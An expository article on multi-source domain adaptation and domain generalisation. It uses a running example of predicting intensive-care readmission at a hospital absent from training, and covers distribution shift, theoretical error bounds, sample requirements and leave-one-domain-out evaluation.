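# Multi-source domain adaptation and domain generalisation: predicting for a population outside the training datasets

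## The two problems and the terms needed to state them

Multi-source domain adaptation (MSDA) and domain generalisation (DG) are machine learning problems in which a model is trained on labelled datasets from several populations and must make predictions for another population that has supplied no labels. Suppose five hospitals share the records of their intensive-care patients, including whether each patient returned to intensive care or died within a week of leaving it. A sixth hospital wants a model that estimates this risk before discharge. If it can supply its own patients' records before the model is trained, but without the outcomes, the problem is MSDA. If it can't supply any records, or if the developers don't yet know which hospital the sixth will be, the problem is DG.

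Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tried a smaller version of this with three Dutch hospitals. They trained one model on the combined records of two teaching hospitals and tested it on an academic hospital in Amsterdam. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined model scored 0.711 in Amsterdam, while models trained on each teaching hospital alone scored 0.697 and 0.705, so combining the data helped only a little. A model trained on Amsterdam's own labelled records scored 0.765. MSDA and DG methods are meant to close gaps of this kind without the local labels.

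### Domains and the pooled model

X stands for the covariates, which are the model's inputs about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. Y stands for the label, here readmission or death within seven days. A domain is one population or data source, and the theory represents it by a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of covariates and label. Each hospital is a domain. The five with labelled training data are the source domains, and the sixth is the target domain. Most work on these two problems uses "domain" for the whole joint distribution, but Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, note that it can also mean the covariates and their distribution alone, with "task" for the labels and how they depend on the covariates.

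The obvious thing to do with five datasets is to stack them and fit one model. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some class of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. Pooled ERM does this on all the source data together. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, take the average loss L_i(f) within each of N source domains, where domain i has n_i examples and ℓ is the loss on a single one, and minimise the mean of these averages:

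$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{L_1(f) + \cdots + L_N(f)}{N}, \qquad L_i(f) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} \ell\big(f(x_{ij}), y_{ij}\big)$$

This version weights every hospital equally, whatever its size. Stacking the records instead weights every patient equally, so larger hospitals have more influence. For example, one of the two Dutch teaching hospitals had 19,417 patients and the other 10,092. The two versions are equivalent only when the datasets are the same size, but the literature calls both "pooling". In both versions, f takes a single patient's covariates as input, with no separate information about which hospital the patient is in.

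A pooled model's in-distribution performance is its performance on new data from the source domains, and its out-of-distribution performance is its performance on a domain that played no part in training. The first can greatly overestimate the second. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest radiographs pooled from two American hospital systems. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new radiographs from those two systems and 0.815 on radiographs from a third.

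### What each problem supplies

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares learning problems by their inputs in a table, adapted below. The last row, for a sixth hospital that labels a few of its records, is there for contrast.

| Problem | Available for training | Available at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled records from one hospital | Covariates of new patients in the same hospital |
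| MSDA | Labelled records from five hospitals, unlabelled records from the sixth | Covariates of patients in the sixth |
| DG | Labelled records from five hospitals | Covariates of patients in a hospital absent from training |
| Adaptation with a few target labels | Labelled records from five hospitals, a few labelled records from the sixth, often with unlabelled ones | Covariates of patients in the sixth |

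Neither MSDA nor DG allows any target labels before the model goes into use, which rules out choosing the model's settings by testing them on labelled patients from the sixth hospital. Both problems also usually assume that the possible labels are the same in every domain, and *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of DG.

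### Three ways in which hospitals differ

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and the usual kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes between domains.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of X differs but the probability of Y given X stays the same. The Dutch teaching hospital in Rotterdam performs no cardiac surgery, while cardiac surgery patients make up a large share of intensive care in the other two hospitals. If patients with the same measurements run the same risk in every hospital, then only the mix of patients differs, and the best possible predictor is the same in all three. A fitted model can still predict less well when the mix changes. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) points out that a model that cannot represent the true relationship exactly is an approximation,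 and how closely it approximates that relationship depends on the distribution of X.

Differences in covariates between hospitals are common. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three intensive-care cohorts, two American and one Swiss, with 216,536 stays in total. For each pair of cohorts, between 18 and 29 of 48 repeatedly measured variables differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. With that many stays, even trivial differences reach significance, so the effect sizes are more informative. The two American cohorts differed significantly on the most variables (29), but only seven variables had a medium or large effect size, compared with 16 and 18 in the two pairs that included the Swiss cohort.

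The populations may differ in more than their covariates. In the Dutch data, the model from the teaching hospital that performs cardiac surgery predicted an average risk of 4.7% for its own cardiac patients, close to the 4.3% who had the outcome. For Amsterdam's cardiac patients it predicted 8.5%, but only 2.2% had the outcome. The model may have extrapolated badly to patients unlike those it was fitted on. Or similar patients may have had a lower risk in Amsterdam, in which case this was not pure covariate shift.

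Label shift is the case where the frequencies of the labels differ and the distribution of X given Y stays the same. Zech and colleagues' three hospital systems differed enormously in the share of radiographs labelled as pneumonia: 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in Indiana. Suppose for a moment that pneumonia looks the same on film everywhere, and so does its absence. Bayes' rule then gives the correction from a source S to a target T:

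$$\frac{P_T(Y=1\mid x)}{P_T(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P_S(Y=1\mid x)}{P_S(Y=0\mid x)} \times \frac{P_T(Y=1)\,/\,P_T(Y=0)}{P_S(Y=1)\,/\,P_S(Y=0)}$$

Under label shift, a radiograph that should get a probability of 50% at Mount Sinai should get about 2% in Indiana. The probability of Y given X therefore changes, but one can correct for this after learning the new label frequencies. Label shift alone does not account for the differences in these data, however. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the radiograph alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. That would be impossible if the hospitals' images differed only in how often they showed pneumonia.

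Posterior drift means that the probability of Y given X differs between domains, so the best prediction for the same patient can differ. It is easiest to see when the label records a decision. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports that models developed on data from many institutions to predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care did much worse at one site, while models built there by the same method did well. The likely explanation, according to the researchers, is that where a child receives care depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols as well as on the child. Differences in how the label is defined have the same effect. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, cite a sepsis model from the records vendor Epic, which lost accuracy in an outside evaluation at least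 partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

How much drift matters depends on how the prediction is used. If a patient's true risk is 10% in one hospital and 20% in another, the best yes-or-no guess is "no" in both. But a doctor in the second hospital who needs the risk itself would get half the true value from a model fitted to the first. Zhu and colleagues, who focus on classification, use "posterior drift" only for cases where the best guess changes for a substantial share of inputs.

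Terminology varies between papers. Label shift is also called "target shift", and *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* calls posterior drift "concept drift". *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* applies "covariate shift" to any difference in P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) also changes. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a widely used survey, uses "label shift" differently, to mean a change in the set of possible labels.

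The distinction matters for MSDA because unlabelled records reveal some shifts and hide others. The sixth hospital's covariates show directly how its patients differ from those of the other five, but they reveal its label frequencies only if we assume that P(X | Y) is unchanged. Posterior drift may not be detectable at all, because two hospitals with identical patients and different admission rules produce identical unlabelled data. Every MSDA method therefore assumes something about how the target relates to the sources. Much current research tries to weaken these assumptions. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing methods often need label frequencies to be the same in every domain, or hidden factors to be independent of one another.

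### How the two problems arose

The practical problem is much older than either name. Lasko and colleagues trace it to Homer Warner's 1961 model, the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on data from elsewhere. A follow-up study with data from three sites found the same failure and attributed it to differing conditional probabilities.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) gave an early theoretical treatment of several sources in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*. They considered cases such as speech recognition, where the original recordings may be gone and only the models remain. For each source i, their learner receives the input distribution D_i and a model h_i whose expected loss on that source is at most ε. The target is a mixture of the sources with proportions λ_i, as if every patient in the sixth hospital had come from one of the other five in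 those proportions.

Simply averaging the models can fail badly. Take one hospital that sees only patients of type *a*, who all have the outcome, and another that sees only type *b*, who never do. The constant predictions 1 and 0 are perfect at home. In a hospital with equal numbers of both types, any weighted average of the two constants has an expected absolute error of one half. Mansour and colleagues instead weighted each model by how common the particular input is in its source:

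$$h(x) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i D_i(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j D_j(x)}\, h_i(x)$$

Type *a* patients now get the first hospital's model and type *b* patients the second's, and the error vanishes. In general, this rule has loss at most ε when the proportions are known. For any fixed true labelling function, there is also a single set of weights that achieves practically the same loss on *every* mixture, although the proof does not show how to find them. The guarantee depends heavily on the mixture assumption, which excludes a sixth hospital with a new kind of patient, and on the sources agreeing about the labels. Still, a rule that works for every mixture needs no data from the target, which looks more like DG than MSDA.

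DG began with the analysis of blood samples by flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of single cells. Before a diagnosis, an expert has to mark the cells of the relevant type on scatter plots, a slow job known as gating. Blanchard, Lee and Scott wanted to automate gating in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). Each patient is a domain and each cell an example. The expert gates a new patient by looking at all of that patient's cells, and the predictor uses the same information. It has the form f(P_X, x), where x is the cell and P_X is the distribution of all the patient's unlabelled cells. To compare two cells, the algorithm multiplies the similarity of the cells by the similarity of the two patients' samples, so labels from patients whose samples resemble the new patient's carry more weight.

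The pooled baseline was hard to beat from the first experiment, which used 10 patients for training and 25 others for testing. The new method misclassified 2.29% of cells and the pooled baseline 2.32%. The paper presented this as a proof of concept, and a difference of 0.03 percentage points on one small dataset is hardly more than that.

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf named the problem of domain generalisation in 2013. They objected that domain adaptation has to be repeated for every new patient, which is impractical in diagnosis because time is short. They wanted a classifier that carries over to new patients without retraining, but their formal objective was still a function of both P_X and x.

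Most later work dropped P_X. Zhu and colleagues document this change by citing the definitions in two surveys, one by Zhou and colleagues, in which the goal is a function from x alone to a label. They attribute the change largely to the datasets. The field moved from flow cytometry to images, and a dog is still a dog in a photograph or a sketch, so one classifier can serve every domain and knowing the domain adds little. The narrower definition is now standard. *Towards Multimodal Domain Generalization with Few Labels* (2026), for instance, rules out any adaptation at test time.

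Surveys tend to separate the two problems by whether the method has access to the target's covariates, which fits current usage but not the original formulation of DG. MSDA uses the sixth hospital's unlabelled records during training. DG as Blanchard, Lee and Scott conceived it uses them at prediction time, after the model is fitted. DG as most people now practise it uses one patient's record at a time. Blanchard and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the data available in MSDA and in their version of DG are the same, and that algorithms for one may be applied to the other. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places methods that use target data at prediction time between the two fields. For the sixth hospital, the useful questions are whether it can collect a batch of unlabelled records and whether anyone can then retrain the model.

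### One hospital or any hospital

The problems also differ in what counts as success, and this difference survives even when the data are the same. MSDA has one fixed target distribution P_T, and it judges a predictor by the expected loss there:

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

DG in its original form treats the hospitals as independent draws from a distribution μ over possible hospitals, and averages over a new draw as well as over the patients in it:

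$$R_{\mathrm{DG}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

In the 2011 version, f also receives P_X. Some DG work replaces the average over hospitals with the worst case among them. These criteria can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model errs on 5% of patients in nineteen hospitals and on 40% in the twentieth, and another errs on 8% everywhere. The first has a lower average error (6.75%) but a much higher worst-case error. In an MSDA problem, where the target is fixed, the second model is the better choice if the target is the twentieth hospital, and the first is better otherwise.

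Averaging over hospitals also changes what counts as a large dataset. For their kernel method, Blanchard and colleagues bounded the gap between average training loss and expected loss in a new domain by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of source domains. Halving that bound takes twenty hospitals instead of five, and adding a million records from the original five does not change it. The best achievable error is also typically higher in DG than for a known target, because the target's covariates need not determine how its labels behave. All of this assumes that the sixth hospital is drawn from the same μ as the others, so records volunteered by five large teaching hospitals may be of little use for predicting outcomes at a small rural one.

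## What knowledge of the target population can and cannot gain

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best predictor designed to work at any hospital cannot outperform the best one designed for a known hospital. They gave a condition under which the two perform equally well, but did not determine how large the gap can otherwise be. Zhu and colleagues bounded the gap in a paper first titled *A Tale of Two ERMs*, which compares the lowest error any predictor could reach with no, partial and full information about the domain. These limits assume a predictor that already has all the relevant probabilities exactly right, so more data or a larger model cannot improve on them.

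### Three levels of error

Nature first draws a domain D, then a patient (X, Y) from it. The predictor may also see a marker M, which is anything observable about the domain, such as a written description of the hospital or the distribution of its patients' covariates. The marker carries no information about the patient beyond what D itself would give. With an error counted whenever the predicted label is wrong, the lowest achievable error rates are

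$$R_{\text{pool}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X)\big],\quad R_{\text{DI}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X,M)\big],\quad R_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X,D)\big]$$

where DI stands for "domain-informed". They always come in the order R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full. A predictor that sees M can ignore it, so M cannot hurt. A predictor that sees D has no further use for M, so it does at least as well as one that sees only M.

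Suppose a patient is equally likely to come from population A or population B. For half of the inputs, the "agreed" ones, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in both populations. For the other half, the "disputed" ones, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B.

| What the predictor sees | Error on agreed inputs | Error on disputed inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
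| Covariates and a marker that names the population correctly 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Covariates and the population itself | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without domain information, a disputed input has label 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, so no predictor can do better than chance on it. When the marker indicates A, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so guessing 1 is wrong 26% of the time. The error is the same when the marker indicates B and the guess is 0. If the marker is right with probability q, for q between 0.5 and 1, the error over all inputs, disputed or not, is 0.5 − 0.4q, so it falls by four percentage points for every ten-point gain in the marker's accuracy.

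In this example, unlabelled records can't supply the marker because A and B have the same covariates, so the limit stays at 0.30 with those records alone. Unlabelled records help only if hospitals with different patients also tend to label differently, and if that pattern can be learned from the source hospitals. Otherwise the marker has to come from other information. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, it is an annotator's demographic profile, a reviewer's other reviews or a short description of an image's style. The predictor also has to learn what the marker implies about the labels, and five source hospitals provide only five values of it. The three limits don't account for the difficulty of learning from so few values.

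How much a marker gains depends on how often it changes the best guess, and on how sure the new guess is. Let f_pool and f_DI be the best predictors without and with the marker, and let the margin γ(x, m) be the probability of the most likely label given x and m, minus that of the runner-up. Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}(X)\neq f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\}\big]\;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}}(X)\neq f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\big)$$

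Using the marker helps only where the two predictors disagree. There, f_DI picks the most likely label given the marker and f_pool picks one that is at best the second most likely, so the gain is at least the margin and at most 1. In the example, the labels are tied for f_pool on disputed inputs. Suppose it breaks the tie by always predicting 1. It then disagrees with f_DI whenever the marker is B on a disputed input, which is a quarter of all cases, and the margin there is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. By the theorem, the gain is between 0.12 and 0.25, and the true gain is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. With only two possible labels, the lower bound is always exact because f_pool must pick the second most likely label whenever it disagrees with f_DI.

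The same argument bounds the gap between partial and full knowledge, with D in place of the marker. In the example, the marker leads to the wrong guess on a fifth of the disputed inputs, or 10% of all cases. Multiplying that 10% by the margin under full knowledge, 0.8, gives 0.08, which equals the gap between 0.18 and 0.10.

Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the gain for a class of problems with posterior drift. If the margin is at least γ everywhere, and the best guesses for two markers drawn independently for the same input differ with probability at least ε, then R_pool − R_DI is at least γε/2. When the best guesses differ, a single pooled guess must be wrong for at least one of the two markers. The pooled guess therefore differs from the best guess for a randomly drawn marker with probability at least ε/2, and each time it does, it adds at least γ to the expected loss. In the example,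 γ = 0.48 and ε = 0.25, so the guaranteed gain is 0.06, half the true gain.

### When domain information gains nothing

If the same classifier is best in every domain, the three error levels are equal. Zhu and colleagues call this the universal Bayes classifier case and think it describes the usual image benchmarks, where pooled ERM has been hard to beat. P(Y | X) may still vary between domains. For example, if the disputed inputs had label 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, the best guess would be 1 in both. The error on those inputs would average 0.25, no matter what information about the population the predictor was given.

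A weak marker can also fail to reduce error even when full knowledge of the population would. If the probabilities on disputed inputs were instead 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, full knowledge would cut the error on those inputs from 0.35 to 0.25. But when a marker indicates B, switching the guess to 0 reduces the error only if the marker is right more than 80% of the time, so a marker with 70% accuracy gives no improvement.

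Even where the limits are equal, a marker can help a model that is too simple. Zhu and colleagues construct a case like that of two laboratories reporting the same substance on different scales. One reports values from 0 to 2, with illness above 1, and the other values from 4 to 6, with illness above 5. The ranges don't overlap, so the value alone determines the right answer, but a model with a single cut-off can't represent this. If 60% of patients use the first laboratory, the best cut-off is 1, which misclassifies half of the second laboratory's patients, or 20% of the total. With the laboratory's name as an extra input, a linear model makes no errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain vanishes as models become more flexible.

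### What unlabelled target records can establish

In MSDA the natural aim is R_full for the one target hospital. The classic account of when a model trained elsewhere can get near it is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take a source S, a target T, two possible labels and a class H of models. For every model h in H,

$$R_T(h)\;\le\; R_S(h)+\tfrac12\, d(S,T)+\lambda$$

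$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{g,g'\in H}\big|P_S(g(X)\neq g'(X))-P_T(g(X)\neq g'(X))\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[R_S(g)+R_T(g)\big]$$

The source error R_S(h) is estimated from labelled source data. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the disagreement between two models can differ between the source and target covariate distributions. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single model can achieve.

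To prove the bound, let g* be that best joint model. On the target, h is wrong only where g* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most d(S, T)/2 higher than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of the target error of g*, d(S, T)/2, and the source errors of h and g*.

Unlabelled records from the source and target are enough to estimate d(S, T), because whether two models disagree on a record depends only on its covariates. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source records from target records. The better it does this, the larger the estimated divergence. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate converges as the samples grow, provided that H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models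 in H can label in every possible way.

The joint error λ depends on target labels, which unlabelled records can't replace. When A is the source and B is the target, the divergence is zero because the two populations have the same covariates. A model that always predicts 1 has an error of 0.10 in A and 0.50 in B. On disputed inputs, any prediction that is good in one population is bad in the other, so λ is 0.60 and the bound on the model's error in B is 0.70. In a population B′ with the same covariates as B but the labels of A, λ would be 0.20 and the model's error would be 0.10. B and B′ produce identical unlabelled records, so no method can distinguish between them using only those records.

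This is why every MSDA method has to assume something about the target that unlabelled data can't test. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model in the class works well on both source and target, though the labelling rules may differ. If no model does, they see no hope of finding a good target model by training on the source. A method can reduce the divergence by learning a representation in which the hospitals look alike, but λ may be larger in that representation.

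With several sources, the developer also chooses how much weight α_j to give each one. Let S_α be the mixture of sources in those proportions. A model trained on the weighted data has a target error that exceeds the best possible by at most the sum of a sampling term, d(S_α, T), and twice the joint error for S_α and T. Unequal weights can make the mixture resemble the target, for example when one source hospital treats mostly surgical patients, another treats mostly medical ones, and the target treats both. But they also make the sampling term larger. With five datasets of equal size, putting all the weight on one multiplies that term by √5, or about 2.2. The bound describes this trade-off, but its joint error term remains unknown.

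### How well the bound explains real models

The bound often gives no useful numerical limit on target error. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory by classifying product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the estimated distance between source and target was by itself well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They defended only the shape of their curves, which correctly showed higher target error for more distant sources.

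Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, ran a much larger test. They trained about 12,000 neural networks by pooled ERM on three image collections, with 100 random settings for each combination of source domains. They then tested whether the theory could rank the networks by their error on an unseen domain, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. The full bound for several sources reached 0.496, but it includes λ, which they computed with the target's labels. Without λ, the correlation fell to 0.136. The ordinary error on held-out source data, which needs no target records, reached 0.712.

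The bound held in these experiments, but it was loose because the divergence was large while λ was small. A classifier could easily tell the source images from the target images, yet many networks still did well on the target. This can happen whenever the domains are far apart in a direction unrelated to the label. For example, if all the target images lie to the right of the source images and a horizontal line separates the classes in both, the divergence is large but accuracy does not fall. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that a low divergence seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

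The networks had not adapted to the target, so this result does not test adaptation methods directly, but it is evidence against using the measured distance between two hospitals to forecast how well a model will transfer. Source error predicted target error well, but only in comparisons of networks facing the same target, so it helps with choosing among models and not with estimating how much accuracy a model will lose at a new hospital. In all three collections, an image's label also means the same thing in every domain. Where the meaning differs, as in populations A and B, a model with low source error can have a target error of one half.

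### How many source domains are enough

The error levels above assume exact knowledge of the probabilities. A developer of a DG model has N source domains instead, and even R_pool is out of reach until N is large enough to show what the average domain is like. For pooled ERM, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives a bound much like the one that Blanchard and colleagues found for their kernel method. If the domains are random draws and each has n examples, then for typical classes of models the excess of pooled ERM over the best model in its class shrinks in proportion to

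$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For five hospitals with 10,000 records each, these two quantities are about 0.004 and 0.45. The second clearly dominates, though neither is an error rate, because unknown constants multiply them.

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could escape this. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that in the worst case none can. They let the learner have unlimited data from each of N randomly drawn domains. They assume that the inputs take m possible values, that the model class has a VC dimension of at least m, and that N is at least as large as the VC dimension. Then, for any algorithm, some distribution over domains makes the expected excess error at least

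$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{m-1}{Nh},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}\right\}$$

Here c is a constant, and the excess is over the best single classifier for the average domain, so the theorem concerns how hard it is to reach R_pool. In the hard cases used in the proof, each domain in effect sets its labels by tossing the same set of coins once, and h, between 0 and 1, is the smallest bias those coins may have. The learner has to work out which way each coin tends to fall. A million patients from one hospital show exactly how that hospital's tosses landed, but they still provide only one toss of each coin. Halving the excess error takes twice as many hospitals when the coins are clearly biased, and four times as many when they are nearly fair.

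Wang and colleagues also varied N in an experiment. They used images of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain, and tested on a domain where colour was uninformative. Pooled ERM scored 67.0% with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10, 73.3% with 30 and 74.4% with 192. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, which limits expected accuracy to 75%, so the final score is close to the maximum, and most of the gain came between 4 and 10 domains. However, the design favours pooling because the correlation between colour and label varied uniformly around its value in the test domain, so the average training domain became more like the test domain as N grew. More domains also meant more images. The theorem and the experiment show that too few domains can make DG fail, but a worst-case theorem can't establish that this is why methods fail on any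 particular benchmark.

Each domain must also have some data. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives a minimum number of examples per domain, which rises as the tolerated error falls. It criticises a standard bound for implying that one example per domain would be enough if the number of domains were unlimited. That implication is correct for the average error, because one patient from each of 50,000 randomly chosen hospitals is a random sample from the average hospital. A minimum per domain matters for methods that must estimate something separately in each hospital, such as its error rate.

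*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) offers a guarantee for models trained with a complexity penalty when both domains and records are scarce. It assumes a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, and a kernel method of the kind that Blanchard and colleagues used. The claimed bound on the gap between target error and training error is a sampling term, which a stronger penalty reduces, plus a term for the average distance between sources and target, which no training can reduce. The sampling term is wrong as stated. For ten domains with one record each and a model that has an even chance of being wrong on each record, Zheng's inequality gives a probability of about two in a billion that the observed error exceeds the expected error by 0.1 or more. The true probability is 38%, the same as that of six or more heads in ten coin tosses.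 The proof rescales the deviation in a way that the underlying theorem, McDiarmid's inequality, does not allow. The distance term does not depend on that step, but it exceeds the largest possible loss at moderate distances.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, get a more hopeful answer by using a different criterion. They seek a model whose error is at most a threshold τ, such as 0.3, in almost every new domain. They assume that the domains are drawn at random and that some model in the class has an error of roughly τ − α or less in all of them, for some slack α. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. Their algorithm picks the model with the smallest maximum error across the source domains.

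The number of domains it needs depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some model in the class has an error below τ − α throughout one group and above τ throughout the other. For two hospitals, this means that the class contains a model that works in both, one that works only in the first, one that works only in the second and one that works in neither. The dimension, s, is the size of the largest shattered set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which the chosen model's error exceeds τ is at most of the order of

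$$\frac{s\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, but for a family with a few artificial domains added and a somewhat stricter threshold. The dimension is at most about the VC dimension times log(1/α), and it is 1 if all domains are sufficiently alike. But it depends on every domain that could occur, so a developer with five datasets can't calculate it.

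This does not contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, who allow domains to disagree about the labels and require the learner to approach the best average error. Dwork and colleagues instead assume that an acceptable model exists and only require the learner to find one. For populations A and B, the average of a model's two error rates can't fall below 0.30, so no model stays below 0.30 in both. The assumption therefore fails for any error level below the pooled one, and the guarantee doesn't apply there. Pooled ERM can also fail Dwork and colleagues' criterion. If one model has an error of 0.3 in every domain and another has 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest, pooled ERM selects the second because its average error is only 0.25.

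The guarantees for a new domain that are valid here all require randomly drawn domains, so they do not cover the case of five teaching hospitals and a rural target. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops this requirement and lets an adversary choose both the sources and the target. It assumes only that some model in the class has an error of at most α on every source. A model counts as consistent with the evidence if its error is at most β, a slightly higher level, on all N sources. On any target, the learned model is then guaranteed to do at most ε worse than the *worst* consistent model. This guarantee is useful when the sources are informative, because even the worst consistent model is then good. It is not useful when the five hospitals are nearly identical and the worst consistent model does very badly on the target, as it may.

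For a class with VC dimension V, the total number of labelled source records this takes is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,N\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

The requirement can fall sharply if consistent models are allowed to fail on a small fraction φ of the sources. The factor N then becomes 1/φ, because the learner can collect data from a random subset of the sources. With 1,000 sources and φ = 1%, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100. With five hospitals, the requirement barely falls, because φ must be at least one fifth to exempt even one hospital, and the theorem covers φ only up to one quarter.

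Dwork and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, labelled records from the target do not reduce the number needed from the sources by more than a constant factor until there are on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² of them, which is enough without any source data. That result allows the sources and the target to be unrelated. Real populations usually have more in common, and in the product-review experiments of Ben-David and colleagues, a suitable weighting of many source labels and a few target labels beat either set alone.

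## Setting up a test that stands in for an unseen population

A developer with data from five hospitals can't measure a model's error in a sixth, and the guarantees above are too loose to predict it. The usual substitute is leave-one-domain-out testing, in which the developer trains on four of the hospitals, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each hospital has been the test set once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used this design for DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets whose protocol many later domain generalisation papers follow. Small departures from the design can change a score by more than the choice of method does.

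### Deciding what counts as a domain

The domain should be whatever will be new when the model is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make this the starting point of any validation design. A model trained on data from five hospitals needs a test on new patients if it will be used in those hospitals, and a test on a hospital left out of training if it will be used in a sixth. If two of the five share a laboratory and a records system, and the sixth will share neither, those two should count as one domain, because training on one would make the test on the other too easy.

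In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) had to choose whether to treat groups of experimental subjects or papers as domains. Their data covered 44 groups from 14 papers, with 30 of the groups from a single paper. Treating each group as a domain tests prediction for a new group, possibly from a paper already in the data, whereas treating each paper as a domain tests prediction for a new paper. The results were similar either way, but they might differ in other data.

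If a domain includes more than one person, the test must hold out the whole domain, not just some of the people in it. *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates how demanding a task is for the person doing it, first tests a model on new participants from datasets that also contributed to training. To test transfer to a new domain, it excludes the whole target dataset from both training and model selection.

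### Why a random split of rows overstates performance

Suppose the developer pools the patients from all five hospitals and tests the model on a random fifth. The training data then includes many patients from the same hospital as each test patient. The model can learn each hospital's scanner, coding habits and typical risk, which helps in this test but not at a sixth hospital.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let the outcome be μ + u + e, where μ is the overall average, u is the hospital's deviation from it (variance τ²) and e is variation between patients (variance σ²). Suppose the covariates reveal the hospital, as the radiographs of Zech and colleagues did, and nothing else of use. With unlimited patients, a flexible model learns all five hospital levels, and its mean squared error on a random split is σ². In a sixth hospital it can at best fall back on the average of the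 five levels, and the expected error is

$$\sigma^2+\tau^2\left(1+\tfrac15\right)$$

If σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the random split gives an error of 1.0, but the error at the sixth hospital is 1.6. Leave-one-domain-out testing gives 1.625, which is slightly too high because each model is trained on four hospitals instead of five.

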